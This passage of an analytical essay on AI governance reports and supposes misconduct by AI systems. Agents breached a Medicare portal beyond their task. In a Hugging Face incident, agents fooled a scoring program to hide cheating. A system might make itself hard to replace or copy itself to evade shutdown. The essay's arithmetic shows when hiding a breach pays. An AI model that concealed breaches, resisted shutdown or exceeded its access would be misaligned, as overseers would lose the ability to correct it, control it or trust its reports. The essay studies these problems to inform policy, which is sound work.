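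The argument is sound if the other companies really will continue, but each company can say this about the rest. Anthropic's later delay shows that it would still stop for a while on its own. Investors didn't appear to object, since Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But a broker recommended the shares that day and they joined a major index, so we can't tell how much of the rise, if any, was a response to the delay. A year-long pause would be a better test than a six-week one.

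Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example supports the view that companies can judge their own models case by case. It is weaker evidence for cases where a company misjudges the danger, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, or where the damage falls mostly on other people.

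President Trump objects more broadly that controls would destroy the potential of a technology he calls "almost completely good", though he says people have to watch some bad elements. He also opposes international regulation and wants the United States to keep its lead. A government that accepted limits while its rivals didn't could lose military power as well as income, so governments face the companies' problem on a larger scale. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, adds that big laboratories can afford to follow Amodei's rules while small firms can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Amodei says the rules should apply only to developers of the strongest models, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold.

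Smaller countries may gain less than larger ones from the leading laboratories and suffer as much from a breach. At a summit in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a laboratory should answer for its agents' actions if one of them hacked a Barbadian bank. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports that she also agreed that governments should be able to cut off access to models urgently. But even the countries likely to be harmed hope to benefit from AI, and Mottley wants every country to have the chance to build and use it on its own terms.

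### Can people still switch it off?

Switching off a test that nobody depends on is easy. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped one and lost only some results. Switching off a model that runs hospital appointments, bank payments and company software is harder, because doing so harms people who did nothing wrong.

Suppose that a suspect system, if it is dangerous, would do £10 billion of damage if left running. If shutting it down would cost its users £100 million, the shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If it would cost them £5 billion, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. So the more people rely on a system, the stronger the evidence they need before they act, and gathering that evidence gives the system more time. A system that understood this would also have a reason to make itself hard to replace.

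People can make a shutdown less disruptive by preparing for it. A hospital could keep an older model ready to take over, and a bank could rehearse a day without AI, just as it already prepares for power cuts. A government could also choose a smaller penalty than a shutdown, such as removing a model's access to the internet, as OpenAI did in October. This blocked one of the ways OpenAI's models had caused harm, but the company could still train them.

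Copying can also make a punishment hard to carry out. Suppose a system has put copies of itself on outside computers, and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding every copy is 35 per cent if there are ten, and about 0.5 per cent if there are fifty. If one surviving copy can make more, finding most of them is not enough. Models that anyone can download have this problem from the start, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

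Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, worries about copies that stay inside the developer's systems. She thinks that in about six months the leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden "rogue deployment" within a company, and that such a group might recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. There is no evidence that the July agents did this. The writer Dwarkesh Patel doubts that they did, but argues that they seem to have had the access and skill to do it.

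Institutions have only begun to prepare for this. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to rerun the models and test whether the developer's fixes address the causes. OpenAI plans to centralise its response to incidents and improve its isolation and monitoring of agents. These steps would help against a system that people can still access, but they don't establish who could order a shutdown across several companies and countries, or how anyone would confirm that it was complete.

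### Deterring the developer and deterring the system

Most of the penalties that governments discussed in 2026 were for companies. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that after the Medicare breach, Australia set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. A company that expects a fine or prosecution has a reason to test its agents more carefully and isolate them better. The threat of penalties can work even if the agents know nothing about the law.

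But a penalty can also discourage a company from reporting. Suppose a breach carries a fine of $10 million and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it if the company doesn't report it. A company that cares only about money will report the breach only if the extra penalty for being caught hiding it is at least $90 million. If the fine is cut to $2 million for breaches reported promptly, an extra penalty of $10 million is enough. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The Medicare case suggests that the size of the penalty for not reporting a breach matters at least as much as the size of the penalty for the breach itself.

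Deterring the AI system itself is harder. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending for an internal test, and it had presumably finished that work long before OpenAI found the breach. Nothing anyone did in August could have made that agent worse off. A later model would be deterred only if it knew what had happened to earlier models and expected the same treatment.

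The Hugging Face attack also suggests that a threat of punishment may lead AI systems to hide their breaches instead of obeying. The agents expected a scoring program to fail them for cheating, so they tried to fool it. Suppose a system would gain 20 from a breach and lose 100 if someone caught it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it does better to obey. But if it can give up 5 to conceal the breach and cut that chance to 10 per cent, its expected loss is only 15, which is less than the gain, so it does better to break the rule and hide it. Doubling the penalty would then deter it, unless it could also find a better way to hide the breach.

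Retraining avoids some of these problems because it aims to change what a system does without relying on its fear of punishment. If it works, the next version keeps to the rule even when nobody is watching. Penalties on a developer can also affect the system through retraining, since a company penalized for one breach will want to train the next model differently. But this works only while the developer controls the system. Once a system could escape retraining, fines on the company would no longer influence it, and people would have to threaten something the system itself didn't want to lose.
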